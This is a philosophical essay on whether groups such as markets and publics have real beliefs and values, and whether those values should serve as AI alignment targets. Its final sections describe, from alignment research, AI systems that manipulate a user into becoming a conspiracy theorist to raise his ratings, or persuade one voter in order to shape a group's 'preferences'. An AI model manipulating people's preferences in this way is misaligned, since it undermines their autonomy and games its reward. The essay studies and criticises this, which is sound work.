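A group might be an agent without having a mind. In *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, Lewis-Martin (2022) argues that a group is an individual in its own right if its processes sustain one another (*operational closure*) and each would run down if the others stopped (*precariousness*). A university satisfies both conditions, because academics can't do their jobs without administrators and students, and administrators would soon have no work without academics.

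Two people who agree to paint their house together don't satisfy the conditions, because one can carry on if the other gets hurt. But Lewis-Martin thinks a chain of strangers who link up on a beach to get a lifebelt to a struggling swimmer does satisfy them, since the chain breaks if someone in the middle gives way. List and Pettit disagree, partly because the strangers have no system of beliefs and desires that would let us predict what they will do next.

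Lewis-Martin dismisses talk of what "the market" demands or "the people" want as a metaphorical summary of what individuals do. But markets seem to have a better claim to agency under his own conditions than he allows. Buyers and sellers each come because the other group does, and trade stops if either stays away. If a university counts as an agent for this sort of reason, he needs to explain why a market doesn't. Even if a market were an agent, that would not show that it believes or values anything, because Lewis-Martin doesn't think agents need minds, and his other examples of agents include plants and bacteria.

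Consciousness is a separate question. Eric Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, starts from the view that consciousness depends on how matter is organized. Most people who accept this would grant that a strange enough alien could be conscious, even if its parts were scattered and communicated by signals. The United States, considered as a single thing with people as its parts, also exchanges vast amounts of information among those parts, monitors itself and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists will struggle to explain why a rabbit is conscious and the United States isn't. Readers can take this as a reason to accept that the United States is probably conscious or to doubt materialism.

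Survey participants readily said that Acme had beliefs but resisted saying that it felt joy, so they don't seem to think that having beliefs requires having feelings. Huebner also argues that a system can have a mind without being conscious. If he is right, the United States might have beliefs but no experiences. It might also be conscious without having the beliefs that newspapers attribute to it.

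### Which loose collectives come closest

No crowd, market or public discussed here is organized in the way Huebner requires for beliefs and desires. The rescue chain and markets may be agents in Lewis-Martin's sense, but that doesn't give them attitudes. Science as a whole comes closer, but to meet Huebner's requirements it would need a way to turn its scattered results into a view it could act on, and it would then probably be an organized group.

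Honeybees reach decisions together, though nobody designed their method and no bee speaks for the swarm. A human population could perhaps develop something similar through an online network that passed information between people with different tasks. Even then, it would have only the minimal mind of a swarm, which can choose a nest without having any beliefs or values.

Tollefsen thinks interpretivists could reach much the same conclusion without examining how a group works internally. She suspects that if we tried seriously to make sense of a group, as investigators do when they ask whether a company is legally culpable, the intentional stance would fail wherever the group had no unified perspective. For example, an investigation into a riot would probably soon become a series of investigations into the people who took part.

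## Real attitudes or explanatory convenience

Even if the intentional stance predicted some market better than every rival description, people could still disagree about what this success means. An interpretivist might say that the market really fears inflation, because fearing inflation is nothing more than being predictable in that way. Pettit would say that a group has attitudes of its own only if it is suitably organized. A fictionalist would say that the market fears nothing, but that it is sometimes useful to pretend it does.

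### Centers of gravity and lost socks

Dennett compares beliefs to centers of gravity. An engineer can predict whether a boat will capsize by working out where its center of gravity is, even though that point isn't one of the boat's parts. *Real Patterns* contrasts such points with one Dennett invented, the center of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but doesn't help anyone predict anything. On the view Dennett calls *mild realism*, beliefs are real because ascribing them captures a pattern in behavior that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

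Mild realism allows for ties between interpretations. Dennett imagines two interpreters who ascribe different beliefs to the same person and predict him about equally well, each going wrong on different occasions. He thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right. Such ties are probably rare for people, because they do so many different things, but should be much more common for a market, where the only behavior to interpret is buying and selling. If fear of inflation and fear of default predict the same bond prices, a mild realist may have to say that the market doesn't definitely fear either.

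Tollefsen's modest realism is similar. Ritchie reports that Tollefsen finds functionalism too metaphysically realist to count many groups as agents, and prefers to start from how we make sense of one another. Ritchie asks whose interpretation counts. Two people may interpret Ford differently, and ordinary interpreters make mistakes, but we want one answer to whether Ford believes it should lower its prices. That is a reason to appeal to an ideal interpreter, as Byrne does.

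An ascription could also be true without the attitude being real in any demanding sense. In *Unreal Beliefs*, the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko argues that we often describe people's beliefs truly, but that belief isn't a real category of the kind science discovers. Zawidzki replies that Posłajko's arguments leave several kinds of realism open, including one based on Dennett's theory. Their dispute is about people's beliefs, but if Posłajko is right, a fictionalist who says only that a market's beliefs aren't real hasn't yet distinguished them from Maria's.

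### Pettit's three kinds of fiction

In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) defends what he calls a strong realist position against three kinds of fictionalist.

Some think group agents are *expressive* fictions, or figures of speech. Quinton held this view, as did the nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin, who spoke of groups as agents only for brevity. Pettit answers that an organized group can state its own attitudes and live up to them, so a report of what it believes need not be an indirect report of what its members believe.

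Others think they are *pragmatic* fictions, and that the agency really belongs to whoever speaks for the group. Pettit attributes this view to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a group has no voice except its representative's, and that if the representative is an assembly, the majority's voice counts as everyone's. Hobbes's account works for a dictatorship, where the group's will is the dictator's. Pettit objects that it fails for majority rule, because an assembly that always repeated its majority's views would sometimes contradict itself, as the discursive dilemma shows.

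Still others regard group agents as *theoretical* fictions. Scholars of international relations, for example, may predict a country's defense spending from its "beliefs" about a rival's plans without supposing that countries really believe anything. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) reports that Pettit replies with Dennett's theory that any system we can successfully interpret as an agent is one, and that nothing about its agency is fictional.

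But Pettit accepts that talk of what the bond market or the electorate thinks is sometimes rightly considered metaphorical. So he concedes the first charge for loose collectives, and his defense against the second doesn't help them, since it relies on a group having to settle on consistent views. Only his reply about theoretical fictions could cover a market. If successful interpretation is all that agency requires, a market that could be successfully interpreted would be an agent, however it was organized. To avoid this conclusion, Pettit has to say either that markets can't be successfully interpreted or that agency requires something more. The Challenger case gives some support to the first option, since ascribing a belief to the market did little to predict its later prices.

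Tuomela's view falls between realism and fictionalism. He thinks that a company has no mind and so no attitudes in the full sense, but that its members can collectively accept certain goals and views as the company's and act *as if* it had them. The company's attitudes depend on this acceptance, but they have real effects, because employees act on them when they build factories and sign contracts. Nobody accepts a goal on behalf of a market in this way. If a journalist writes that the market wants lower interest rates, only she and her readers are treating the market as if it wanted something.

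### Members who lie about what they believe

Pettit's reply about theoretical fictions assumes that an observer can predict an organized group by treating it as rational. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, argues that the members' tactics often prevent this. In his example, the three members of a political party vote on three questions:

1. Do greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming?
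2. If they do, should the party support policies to reduce them?
3. Should the party support such policies?

All three members know that emissions cause warming, but two oppose the policies. To make the party oppose them too, those two vote no on every question, including whether emissions cause warming. An observer who follows Dennett's method assumes that the party believes the truths available to it, and so predicts that it will accept that emissions cause warming, but the party denies it.

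The lie in this example doesn't change the party's policy. Since everyone believes that emissions cause warming, anyone who opposes the policies also answers no to the second question, so a majority against them wins without lying. In his later paper, Moen explains that the two might lie anyway because they don't know how the others will vote. A variation makes the lie decisive. Suppose the party supports cuts in emissions if and only if majorities answer yes to three questions:

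| | Do emissions cause warming? | Can the country afford cuts? | Will other countries cut too? | Should the party support cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 believes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 believes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 believes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Party, if everyone is honest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party, if members 2 and 3 deny warming | No | Yes | Yes | No |

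If members 2 and 3 both lie about warming, neither has a reason to stop, because the party would then support cuts. An observer who reasons from the evidence about warming gets the party's stated belief wrong, and probably its policy too. An observer who knows what members 2 and 3 want can get both right. Moen concludes that we should look at the party as a collection of agents. (He calls this taking the physical stance, since the members are the party's physical parts.)

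List and Pettit recognize the problem and want groups to use procedures that are *incentive compatible* with honesty, meaning that no member can get a result she prefers by misreporting her views. Acceptable procedures rarely have this property when the questions are logically connected, as they are here, so List and Pettit suggest changing what members care about, for example by giving honest members more esteem. Moen replies that the intentional stance is supposed to predict real groups, not idealized ones. That seems fair, but a method can fail occasionally and still be useful, and Moen has no data on how often members misreport their views in this way.

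Moen also considers whether individuals have the same problem. Linda denies that emissions cause warming because she doesn't want to consume less. We still regard her as a believer and can explain her denial by that desire. An observer who had studied the party's record might explain its denial the same way, by ascribing to it a desire to avoid cuts. Moen answers that Linda, unlike the party, has no smaller agents inside her with strategies of their own. That is true, but Moen adopts interpretivism for the sake of the argument, and interpretivists are supposed to judge both Linda and the party by what they do. If Linda's desire makes her denial intelligible, it is hard to see why the party's desire wouldn't make its denial intelligible too.

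Strategic lying is less of a problem for some loose collectives than for committees. In the Iowa election market, a trader who thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, but bids as if the chance were 30%, will usually just miss a good bet. Prices could therefore reflect traders' beliefs more faithfully than a party's resolutions reflect its members' beliefs. But a market doesn't become an agent just because its prices aggregate traders' beliefs more faithfully.

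### Explaining the group through its members

Moen's 2023 argument would apply even if groups were predictable. He takes from Dennett the principle of parsimony that we should ascribe no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behavior. List and Pettit accept this principle and think that group agents satisfy it, because a group that corrects inconsistent majorities has views that we can't explain from its members' views alone. Moen agrees that the majorities can be inconsistent, but denies that the group therefore controls its own judgments. He argues that individuals keep control in two ways.

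One is by setting the agenda. In the discursive dilemma, whoever decides which questions the three judges vote on can choose the verdict.

The other is by misreporting. Suppose the court votes on the two conditions for damages, but judges 2 and 3 care only about the verdict. Judge 2 votes that there was no valid contract, and judge 3 votes that the defendant didn't break it, though each believes the opposite. Both conditions then fail two to one, and the defendant pays nothing, as if the court had voted directly on damages. Moen cites a 1970s theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite to show that such opportunities are almost unavoidable. When there are at least three possible outcomes, any procedure other than a dictatorship will sometimes give someone a reason to vote dishonestly.

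The judges' beliefs alone don't determine the verdict, but their beliefs and preferences together might. If the judges vote honestly on the conditions and the defendant has to pay, Moen infers that judges 2 and 3 cared more about the reasons than the verdict. He says we can understand the result as the agenda setter's work "whichever way it goes".

This flexibility is a weakness, because preferences chosen after seeing the verdict explain it no better than the lectern's desire to stay put explains why it doesn't move. An individual-level explanation needs independent evidence of what the judges wanted, such as their votes in earlier cases. Parsimony favors that explanation if it works at least as well as one that treats the court as an agent, but parsimony doesn't guarantee that it will.

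This argument works more easily against a crowd than against a court. Explaining a court's verdict through its judges requires detailed knowledge of the procedure and of what each judge wants. Reicher could explain the St Pauls crowd's choice of targets by norms that most of the participants shared, and the crowd had no procedure that might have committed it to attacking something they wanted to leave alone.

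### Explanations that leave out the details

List and Pettit answer such arguments by comparing members to neurons. As in Dennett's reply to the Martians, one explanation can cover many arrangements of the parts. For example, a central bank's nine-member board can approve a rise in interest rates through any of 256 combinations of votes. "The board wants to keep inflation low" could explain the rise in every case, whereas a list of who voted for it describes only one. Pettit and Frank Jackson argue that detailed and coarse explanations give different information, and that which one we should prefer depends on our purpose.

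Moen accepts this but thinks the comparison with neurons fails because members, unlike neurons, have strategies. A simpler objection is that "Most of the board's members want to keep inflation low" covers the same 256 combinations without ascribing a desire to the board. A realist needs a pattern that continues even when most members would prefer something else.

Roth shows why it is hard to infer a group mind from such a pattern. Three colleagues arriving in Chicago for a conference have to decide whether to take the train from the airport. They will take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each colleague thinks the train fails on just one point, a different one for each. All three therefore privately oppose taking the train, but a majority of two finds it acceptable on every point, so they take it.

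Each of them may get on because she intends to go along with whatever the group decides, perhaps to stay with the others. But then her own intention explains what she does, and we don't need a group mind. The other possibility is that she has no such reason and is acting against her own judgment. That would preserve the gap between the group and its members, but it undermines what Roth calls the practical argument for group minds, which is supposed to show each member why the group has to be consistent. The argument can hardly do that if going along makes no sense from her point of view.

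The explanatory argument avoids this dilemma, since a social scientist can explain what a group does even if its members are irrational. But it faces rival explanations in terms of individuals, and it has another weakness: if we treat a theory only as an instrument for making predictions, its success doesn't show that anything it mentions exists. Roth regards Dennett as an instrumentalist, so he finds it awkward that List and Pettit use the intentional stance to defend a robust realism about groups. Dennett's mild realism makes this less awkward, but it is weaker than the realism List and Pettit want.

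The explanatory argument is the only one available for a market or a public. It could work if some theory predicted the behavior of loose collectives well only when it treated them as agents. But for the riot, share prices, elections and emissions discussed earlier, explanations in terms of individuals, governments or firms did about as well or better.

### Whether "convenient" is an objection

Fictionalists say that ascribing beliefs to groups is merely convenient. For an interpretivist, this may be true of people as well. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of a view he thought interpretivists were converging on. On this view, there are strictly speaking no beliefs or desires, but talk of them is "practically indispensable". Someone who holds it can't treat Maria's fear of inflation as a plain fact and the market's as a mere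 convenience unless there is some further difference between Maria and the market.

The difference between Maria and the market can't simply be that only Maria exists. In *Collectives as Theoretical Entities*, Botting argues that groups and individuals have an equal claim to count as entities, and that words for them refer to something real if we can manipulate it. A central bank can move the bond market, so the market is real by this test. But passing the test doesn't show that the market has beliefs, since engineers can divert a river, which has none. Botting also denies that a group can be an agent in its own right.

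A better answer depends on what we could use instead. Without ascribing beliefs and desires to Maria, we would have to predict her behavior from the state of her brain, which nobody can do. We could stop ascribing them to the market and still ascribe them to traders, as we already do. In practice, then, we need to ascribe beliefs to Maria but probably not to the market. An interpretivist can accept this distinction because it depends on how much the ascriptions help us predict.

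Tollefsen (2025), in *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, objects that fictionalism treats these ascriptions as always false but doesn't explain why they help social scientists, courts and journalists. A fictionalist can answer that false models are often useful. For example, sailors have long navigated by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. There is no such sphere, but astronomy explains why the method works. Similarly, facts about traders could explain why it sometimes helps to say that the market is nervous.

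Tollefsen's own explanation, which draws on the philosopher Victoria McGeer, is that ascribing an attitude can help to create it. If she tells a friend that she intends to go to the gym with him, he will expect her and ask why if she doesn't come, which makes her more likely to go. Tollefsen thinks that we shape institutions in the same way. In her account of a U.S. criminal case, three tellers at the Bank of New England cashed separate checks for one customer. Each check was for less than $10,000, but the total was more, so the bank had to report it. The tellers' supervisor knew the rule but not the transactions. The court acquitted the employees because none of them knew both, but it convicted the bank, ascribing to it its employees' combined knowledge and what followed from that knowledge. According to Tollefsen, banks changed how they operate in response, and most now use software that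 detects such deposits.

If she is right, an ascription to an organization can start as a convenience and become true. The court held the Bank of New England responsible for combining what its employees knew, although nobody there had done so. A bank with the new software does combine that information and can act on it.

People can shape loose collectives too. A report that the market is nervous may make traders nervous, and a police charge can produce the hostility that the commander expected from a crowd. But these effects work by changing what individuals think and do. Even if the report is right, nobody can install software to help the market keep track of what it fears. A loose collective would have to get organized before it could respond as the banks did. Drivers who heard on the radio that rush-hour traffic wanted a new bridge might start a campaign for one, but the desire for the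 bridge would then belong to the campaign, not to the traffic.

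## Whether a predictive ascription has authority over an AI's goals

Suppose the realists are right that collective preferences are not just useful fictions, and a city's public literally prefers driving to taking the bus. Ascribing that preference predicts better than any rival description how residents will travel, where they will shop and which new roads will fill up first. If the city asks an AI system to plan its streets, should the system favor cars because the public prefers them?

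An attitude has *normative authority* if it gives other people a reason to act on it. An *AI target* is a value or goal that designers build an AI system to promote. The public's preference could be real and still have no normative authority over the planner's AI target.

### From predicting to promoting

The objection runs as follows:

1. What justifies ascribing a value to a loose collective is that the ascription helps us predict what the collective will do.
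2. To justify making that value an AI target, designers need a reason to promote it.
3. The fact that an ascription helps us predict behavior is not a reason to promote the ascribed value.
4. So what justifies the ascription doesn't justify the AI target.

Line 3 is just as true of individuals. A detective who ascribes a desire for silver to a burglar may be able to predict the next burglary, but that gives her no reason to help with it. An observer following Dennett's recipe works out which desires a system "ought" to have, but that "ought" is about what it would be rational for the system to want and doesn't oblige anyone else to provide it. Davidson's principle of charity gives the detective no reason to help either, because an interpreter can find the burglar's desire intelligible without endorsing it.

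The argument leaves open whether some other fact could supply the missing reason. Such facts are usually available when we ascribe a desire to Maria. She will probably be better off if she gets what she wants, her life matters, and she can correct us if we have misunderstood her. The objection is therefore only as strong as the case that such facts are usually missing for loose collectives.

### What people choose and what is good for them

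Suppose a resident's journey to work takes this long:

| | If everyone else drives | If everyone else takes the bus |
|---|---|---|
| By car | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| By bus | 50 minutes | 25 minutes |

Driving is faster for each commuter whatever the others do, so everyone drives and arrives after 40 minutes. If they all took the bus, they would arrive after 25. An observer who ascribes a preference for driving to the public will predict the traffic correctly every morning. But a planner that adopted this preference as its AI's goal would keep everyone on the slower commute.

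Even one person's choices can be a poor guide to what is good for him. In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. This reply assumes that whatever the first boy would choose must be best for him, but he would have taken the small apple out of politeness and been sorry to miss the large one. Sen calls this kind of motive *commitment* and argues that it breaks the link economists had assumed between choice and welfare.

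The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing what the chooser believes. Romeo chooses to die because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. Hausman thinks people's preferences are good evidence of their welfare when those people are well informed and are judging what would benefit themselves. It is hard to say whether a public meets these conditions, because its members know different things and some choose for their children or on principle.

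How an observer asks the question matters too. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Their answers may fairly measure what they would enjoy, but the same people might oppose such a model once they considered the law and authors' interests. A designer who added up the answers would be promoting enjoyment, perhaps believing she was promoting people's considered judgment. The paper also cites Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on how preferences adapt to what is available. For example, residents of a city that has never had a good bus service may have stopped wanting one.

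These problems are worse for collectives. The representative consumer in an earlier example preferred a situation that both members of the population thought worse, and when a government's decisions imply contradictory valuations, there is no single value to promote. Inferred preferences can still be a useful guide, because people often choose what is good for them. But then the reason to give them what they choose is that it is good for them, and the ascription to the collective is not part of that reason.

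### Whether the collective itself counts

A defender of the public's authority could say that we should promote the public's values for its own sake, whether or not this benefits the residents. This argument requires the public to have moral standing, meaning that how things go for the public matters in its own right.

Something evidently doesn't gain moral standing just because we can predict it by treating it as rational. Dennett's chess computer was easy to predict from the intentional stance, but nobody was obliged to let it win. A newborn baby matters a great deal, although she has few beliefs and isn't much of a rational agent.

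Many philosophers would deny that any collective has standing of its own. Michael Hartney calls this position *value individualism* in "Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights" (1991). On this view, only the lives of individual people have ultimate value, and communities matter because of what they contribute to those lives. If a minority language is dying out, value individualists can still support schools that teach it, since its speakers may lose friendships, songs and a sense of belonging. They deny only that the language community has a claim beyond those of its members.

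Critics reply that some goods don't divide up this way. Charles Taylor argues that a shared culture is an *irreducibly social* good, because the practices and meanings that make it valuable exist only between people. Dwight Newman argues that a community can have interests beyond the sum of its members' interests. A value individualist could perhaps accept Taylor's point, since a good that people can only have together might still be good because of what it does for each of them. Newman's claim is a more direct challenge. But even if he is right, a community has such interests because of its members' shared life and its continuity over time. A bond market could be far more predictable than a village without having any of this.

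If we gave the collective standing, we would also have to decide how much it counts. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents want a stadium and 40 want a park, and an observer concludes that the town wants a stadium. If the town counts as one more person, its desire hardly matters. If it counts as much as all its residents combined, the score changes from 60–40 to 160–40 because the majority's wish is counted again as the town's, even though no more residents want a stadium.

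Consciousness might change this. If Schwitzgebel is right that materialists should think the United States is probably conscious, it might be able to suffer, and we would have a reason to care about its suffering. But that reason would come from its experiences, and we might have no idea whether giving it what its behavior suggests it wants would improve them.

### Nobody to disown the value

A smoker's behavior clearly shows that she wants cigarettes. She can also say that she wishes she didn't, and ask her friends not to offer her any. Her friends would do better to act on what she says than on predictions based on her behavior.

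Pettit's *The Birth of Ethics* (2018) helps explain why by distinguishing between reporting an attitude and avowing it. If someone merely reports that she seems to want to quit smoking, but keeps smoking, she can say that she misread her own mind. If she *avows* the desire, she gives up that excuse in advance. If she *pledges* to quit, she also gives up the excuse that she has changed her mind. Avowing and pledging give other people something to rely on and to hold the speaker to.

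Organized groups can do this through a spokesperson, as Samsung did in its letter about its recalled phones. Samsung's board could also revise the company's goals or declare that some pattern in its behavior didn't reflect them. A public can do none of these things. If an observer says the city prefers driving, any resident can answer that she would rather take a bus, but she speaks only for herself. Even if half the residents said so, there would be no rule for deciding whether the city had disowned the preference.

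An attitude may not need an owner who can avow it to have authority, since infants and animals can't avow anything and their needs still give us reasons. In those cases, though, we act on what is good for them, and look for signs of pain or contentment when we aren't sure. The public can't avow attitudes either, and unless the critics of value individualism are right, it has no welfare of its own that we could check in the same way. Only a failed prediction could then count against an observer's ascription, and ascribing to the public a preference for driving could yield correct predictions for decades even if the driving makes everyone late.

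### Concepts that explain and concepts that guide

In *Abilities and Obligations*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins offers a more general reason to expect this gap. Collins argues that groups such as humanity and carbon emitters can have abilities without having obligations. These groups are *non-agentive*, meaning that they consist of agents but nobody is committed to making the group's beliefs and preferences fit together.

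She starts with cases in which people can do together what none can do alone. A pianist and a flutist who have never met have the ability to play a duet. The mob that stormed the U.S. Capitol could do so, although no single rioter could. On her analysis, a non-agentive group can produce an outcome if each member can do her part in a pattern of behavior that would robustly secure it. Humanity therefore has the ability to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at 4 p.m. next Tuesday, though it almost certainly won't. Fifty philosophers at a conference don't have the ability to all hit the bull's-eye in darts, because even if each aimed at it, they would all hit it only by luck.

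Collins thinks we should accept such abilities because they help explain things. Suppose thousands of walkers wear a path through a forest over many years. No walker could have made the path alone, but it came about through what people did, not through a quirk of how the plants grew. We record this when we ascribe the ability to make the path to the walkers together.

Unlike predictive ascriptions, obligations are meant to guide action. Collins argues that only something that can make decisions can have obligations, and that non-agentive groups can't make decisions. Even if every human decided to halt climate change, each would control only her own decision, and "humanity decided" would explain nothing that "each human decided" doesn't. She imagines aliens ordering us to halt climate change. Nobody who heard the order could decide to carry it out, because no one person has the power to. Collins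 concludes that humanity is probably able to alleviate global warming but has no obligation to, although individuals do have obligations because of the warming.

If she is right, a concept can apply to a loose collective when we are explaining what happened but not when we are deciding what to do. Values are awkward because we cite them both to explain behavior and as reasons for acting. The minimal view defends only the explanatory use.

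Collins's argument doesn't settle the matter by itself. She suggests only as a hypothesis that other concepts divide in the same way, and she doubts that such groups have motivations. Her conclusion is also about what a group must do, whereas the city's planner needs to know what others should do for the group. Infants have no obligations but do have claims on us, so someone who thinks the public's values matter could accept everything Collins says about obligations and still compare the public to an infant. Answering that comparison requires considering welfare and standing.

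### What the ascription can still contribute

The simplest reply is that a collective's apparent values are evidence of its members' values. Observers learned something about the grievances of St Pauls residents from the choice of targets there. Such evidence may even be better than a survey if people are reluctant to admit what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly treat elicited preferences as information about what people care about.

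A designer can test where a value's authority comes from by asking whether she would drop it on learning that the members didn't hold it. If she would, its authority came from the members. The reply is therefore least useful in the cases that most distinguish the minimal view, where a group is ascribed a value its members don't hold. The two shoppers' combined purchases showed a liking for both bread and cheese, though each shopper wanted only one of them. That combined "taste" predicts what they will buy together, but a helper who used it to give each of them a cheese sandwich would misunderstand what each wanted.

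Another reply draws on conservative thought. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke argued that individuals have only a small private stock of reason and should rely on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages." Friedrich Hayek made an evolutionary version of this argument in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He thought that rules of conduct survive because the groups that follow them do well, and that people can benefit from a rule without being able to say what it is for. If so, an AI system that promoted only the values people can explain might destroy arrangements they depend on.

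Customs may serve purposes that nobody can state, which is a good reason for caution. A planner that wanted to abolish a city's weekly market because nobody could justify it should first find out what else happens there. But this argument supports keeping a practice as a means to things people already care about, such as cheap food and company, and doesn't require ascribing any value to the city. It also depends on the practice having passed a relevant test, since some customs, such as footbinding, survive without benefiting the people who follow them. And Hayek valued such rules partly because people could break them and discover better ones. A powerful system that enforced whatever purpose it had found in a society's customs would stop the experiments that were supposed to improve them.

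The most promising reply is that an ascribed value can gain authority if the members endorse it. Suppose the planner tells residents that their behavior looks like a preference for driving, shows them the journey times and asks whether they want to plan for cars. If they discuss it and vote for cars under fair rules, the city has a new reason to build for cars. If they vote for bus lanes instead, the ascription will still have been useful as a proposal.

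However, endorsement helps because of the procedure the residents used to reach it, and to that extent they are no longer a loose collective. Prediction gave them something to consider, but they had to consider it themselves.

### Choosing an AI target

In AI research, *alignment* is the problem of making AI systems act according to human values or intentions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the dominant approach identifies those values with preferences. Under this approach, an AI system that acts for several people should satisfy their combined preferences.

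A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives this some support. Assume that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that they all agree about the probabilities, and that the system prefers any option that everyone prefers. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ.

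The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Suppose one plan gives Ana a utility of 6 and Ben a utility of 2, and another gives each of them 3. With equal weights of 0.5, the first plan scores higher, 4 to 3. If Ana's weight is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.8, the second scores higher, 3 to 2.8. An observer could look for the weights that best predict what a government does, as economists have done with tax schedules. If those weights were 0.2 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben, the reason might be that Ben's friends are good at lobbying. To justify making these weights an AI's target, someone would also have to argue that Ben should count four times as much as Ana.

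The authority objection therefore applies to aggregated preferences even if nobody believes in group minds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object on practical grounds that working out and satisfying all of humanity's preferences would be an intractable planning problem, and that no company with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. They think preferences can serve as evidence of our values but shouldn't be the target.

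They think existing methods already reflect this better than the usual descriptions of them suggest. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. The people comparing answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than what they want for themselves, though developers often describe the method as aligning the model with people's preferences. Their judgments are evidence of how well an answer meets a standard. This evidence can be bad. If most of the judges don't notice a form of discrimination, for example, a majority vote won't correct the mistake.

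Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing aggregate preferences with standards that suit each system's role and that the people affected have negotiated. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should respect its user's values without harming others. They call the approach broadly *contractualist*, after theories on which principles get their force from fair agreement. It needs institutions in which people can reach agreements. They remark that we had better make sure "that a 'we' exists to endorse" the resulting standards, and loose collectives lack such a "we".

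Gabriel and Keeling (2025) present a similar view in *A Matter of Principle?*. They criticize two popular proposals, aligning AI systems with human intentions and aligning them with the ideal of being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance and that neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's actions to the people it affects, who may disagree deeply about what is valuable. They propose instead to align AI systems with principles that result from fair processes. By this standard, it wouldn't be enough to tell a resident who has lost her bus route that the decision matched a pattern in her city's behavior, because she could accept that and still ask why she should lose the route.

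Fair agreement has its own problems, since people disagree about what makes a process fair, and children and future generations can't take part. When actual agreement is out of reach, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow AI systems to follow norms that people *would* agree to. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, likewise suggest that a method centered on impartial deliberation could identify principles for alignment. But a claim about what people would agree to is itself a prediction, so a designer could repeat the original mistake and call it agreement. She has to predict more than whether residents will drive tomorrow. She has to work out what each of them could accept after hearing the others' reasons, and actual residents need a way to tell her if she got it wrong.

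Law is another possible target for alignment. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues for a "law-first approach" and contrasts it with earlier views that treated law as a constraint imposed on AI from above. Following a society's laws is different from promoting the values an observer infers from them. A legislature passed the speed limit and can change it, and drivers know what it requires, but no one enacted or can repeal the value of a life that an observer calculates from it. Laws can be unjust, but people can hold their makers responsible.

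### Making a public easier to predict

A powerful AI system would change the public's preferences as well as study them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that algorithms that choose what people see online, if designed to maximize clicks, can get more clicks by making users more predictable, because it is easier to choose things that a predictable user will click on.

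*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) shows how such incentives arise. In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially hates the idea and rates the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. Over three steps, exposing him every time earns the system −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the system's goal is to maximize the ratings Bob gives at each moment, it does best to convert him whenever it has more than two steps. It needs no instruction to manipulate him, because changing his preferences produces the highest total rating.

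Relying on people's initial preferences can also harm them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. The same approach would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he was one when the system first learned his preferences.

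They compare eight ways of defining the goal and find flaws in all of them. Some encourage objectionable influence, while others are so cautious that the system may do nothing. For example, one rule allows only policies that every version of a person would find at least as good as inaction. Neither version of Bob would object to a system that followed this rule, because it would leave him alone.

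Their model covers one person, and they are concerned with people becoming easier to satisfy. The danger is worse for a population if designers accept the minimal view and treat its ascriptions as authoritative. A system could then make an ascription true by making the public behave more like an agent with a certain value, and cite the public's value as its reason for doing so.

Requiring a predictive gain gives some protection. If a system persuaded everyone to do the same thing every day, "same as yesterday" would predict them perfectly, and beliefs and desires would add nothing, as with the lectern. But a system could also make a population more coherent. Ana, Ben and Cara's majorities formed a cycle over the budget surplus. To break the cycle, a system need only persuade one of them to swap her or his top two choices:

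| Who swaps their top two choices | What the majorities then prefer, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ana | Hospitals, repaying debt, tax cut |
| Ben | Repaying debt, tax cut, hospitals |
| Cara | Tax cut, hospitals, repaying debt |

Whichever person the system picks, the group ends up with a consistent ranking that an observer could use to predict its votes. If the system is instructed to carry out the group's coherent preference, it can satisfy that instruction by talking to one of the three voters, without the other two changing their minds about anything. Its choice of voter then determines what the group "values."

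This kind of influence also weakens the replies that gave ascriptions some use. The public's behavior becomes worse evidence of what its members valued before the system arrived, and a vote to endorse the result means less if the system shaped the voters' opinions. Designers might be able to estimate the system's influence by leaving some districts out and comparing how opinions change there and elsewhere, provided people in different districts don't talk to one another much.

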